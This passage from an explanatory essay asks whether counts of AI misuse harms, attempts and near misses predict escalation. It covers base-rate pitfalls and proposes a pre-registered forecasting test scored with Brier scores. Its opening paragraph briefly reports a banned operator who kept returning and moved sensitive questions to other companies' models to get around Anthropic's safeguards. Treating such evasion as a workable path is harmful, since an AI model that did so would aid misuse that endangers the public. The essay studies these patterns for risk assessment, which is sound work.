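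The cases are more useful as evidence of people's interest in misuse and their persistence. Anthropic blocked one group's requests and banned its accounts, but the operator returned within days and later sent sensitive questions to other companies' models instead. In another case, the safeguards on stronger models left a researcher using only weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks limited the help the researcher received. Such cases suggest that people will keep trying to get around the safeguards, but they don't show when, or whether, anyone will be hurt.

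Unlike the other two episodes, this one has no outcome yet against which to judge the three counts.

### What three episodes can't settle

All three episodes are well known because something alarming happened or people expected it to. A fair comparison would also include the times when attempts rose and no harm followed, which few people write about. The industrial control systems that mass attackers ignored for years are one example.

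Leaving out periods without an escalation can make a poor warning sign look excellent. Suppose researchers study ten episodes of escalation and find that attempts had risen before eight of them, which looks like an 80% success rate. But suppose attempts had also risen before 40 of 100 quiet periods. Then only 8 of the 48 rises, or 17%, came before an escalation. That is still higher than the 9% of all periods that were escalations, so a rise is some evidence, but it would usually be a false alarm.

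Interventions cause the opposite error by making a good warning look bad. If a rise in near misses leads banks to change their checks, and the expected thefts then don't happen, the forecast will look wrong. The same problem arises when police foil terrorist plots. In each of these three episodes somebody intervened, by banning accounts, exposing fakes or blocking requests, so nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

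### Designing a fair test

A better test would start with forecasts registered in advance. The organisers could divide forecasters at random into five groups. Three groups would each get only one count: past harms, past attempts or past near misses. The fourth would get all three counts, and the fifth would also get test results showing what current AI models can do, since the counts missed a change in capability in 2025. A simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this year, would provide a baseline.

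Each of the three senses of escalation needs its own question.

| Sense of escalation | Example question for the coming year | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More harms | Will voice-clone thefts from companies rise by at least 25%? | A survey of companies that keeps the same method |
| More damage per event | Will the average loss per theft rise by at least 25%? | Audited insurance claims |
| A new kind of harm | Will AI misuse hurt someone in a way that isn't on an agreed list? | A panel that hasn't seen the forecasts |

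Data on the outcome should come from a source that none of the forecasters used. Otherwise, a bank that gets better at detecting fraud could raise the counts of both attempts and harms, and attempts would seem to predict harms.

Each forecast should be a probability. A common way to score it is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

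score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A forecast's score can depend on how the question is worded. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rated the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means 25% to 35% on the British government's scale. In November 2026 Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI attack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). If that attack counts, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would score. But Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that the threat level Google announced still involves at least one human operator. If the attack doesn't count and no other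 does before the deadline, the 30% forecast scores 0.09. The organisers would therefore have to define "fully automated" and "advanced", and set an exact deadline, before anyone made a forecast.

Forecasts also need rules for interventions. Forecasters could give one probability for what happens if banks introduce a new check and another for what happens if they don't, and be scored only on the one that applies. This works best if the decision to introduce the check doesn't depend on the threat. For example, a bank could introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its business customers, and for the rest a year later. The customers who waited would show what happens without the check.

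The test would need many more than three cases. If forecasts from one count beat those from another 60% of the time, about 200 independent questions would be needed for a good chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. Twenty-five types of crime in four countries would provide 100 questions a year, but the same gang or AI model can affect several of them at once, so two years might not be enough. New kinds of harm are rarer, and it could take a decade or more to find out which count predicts them best.
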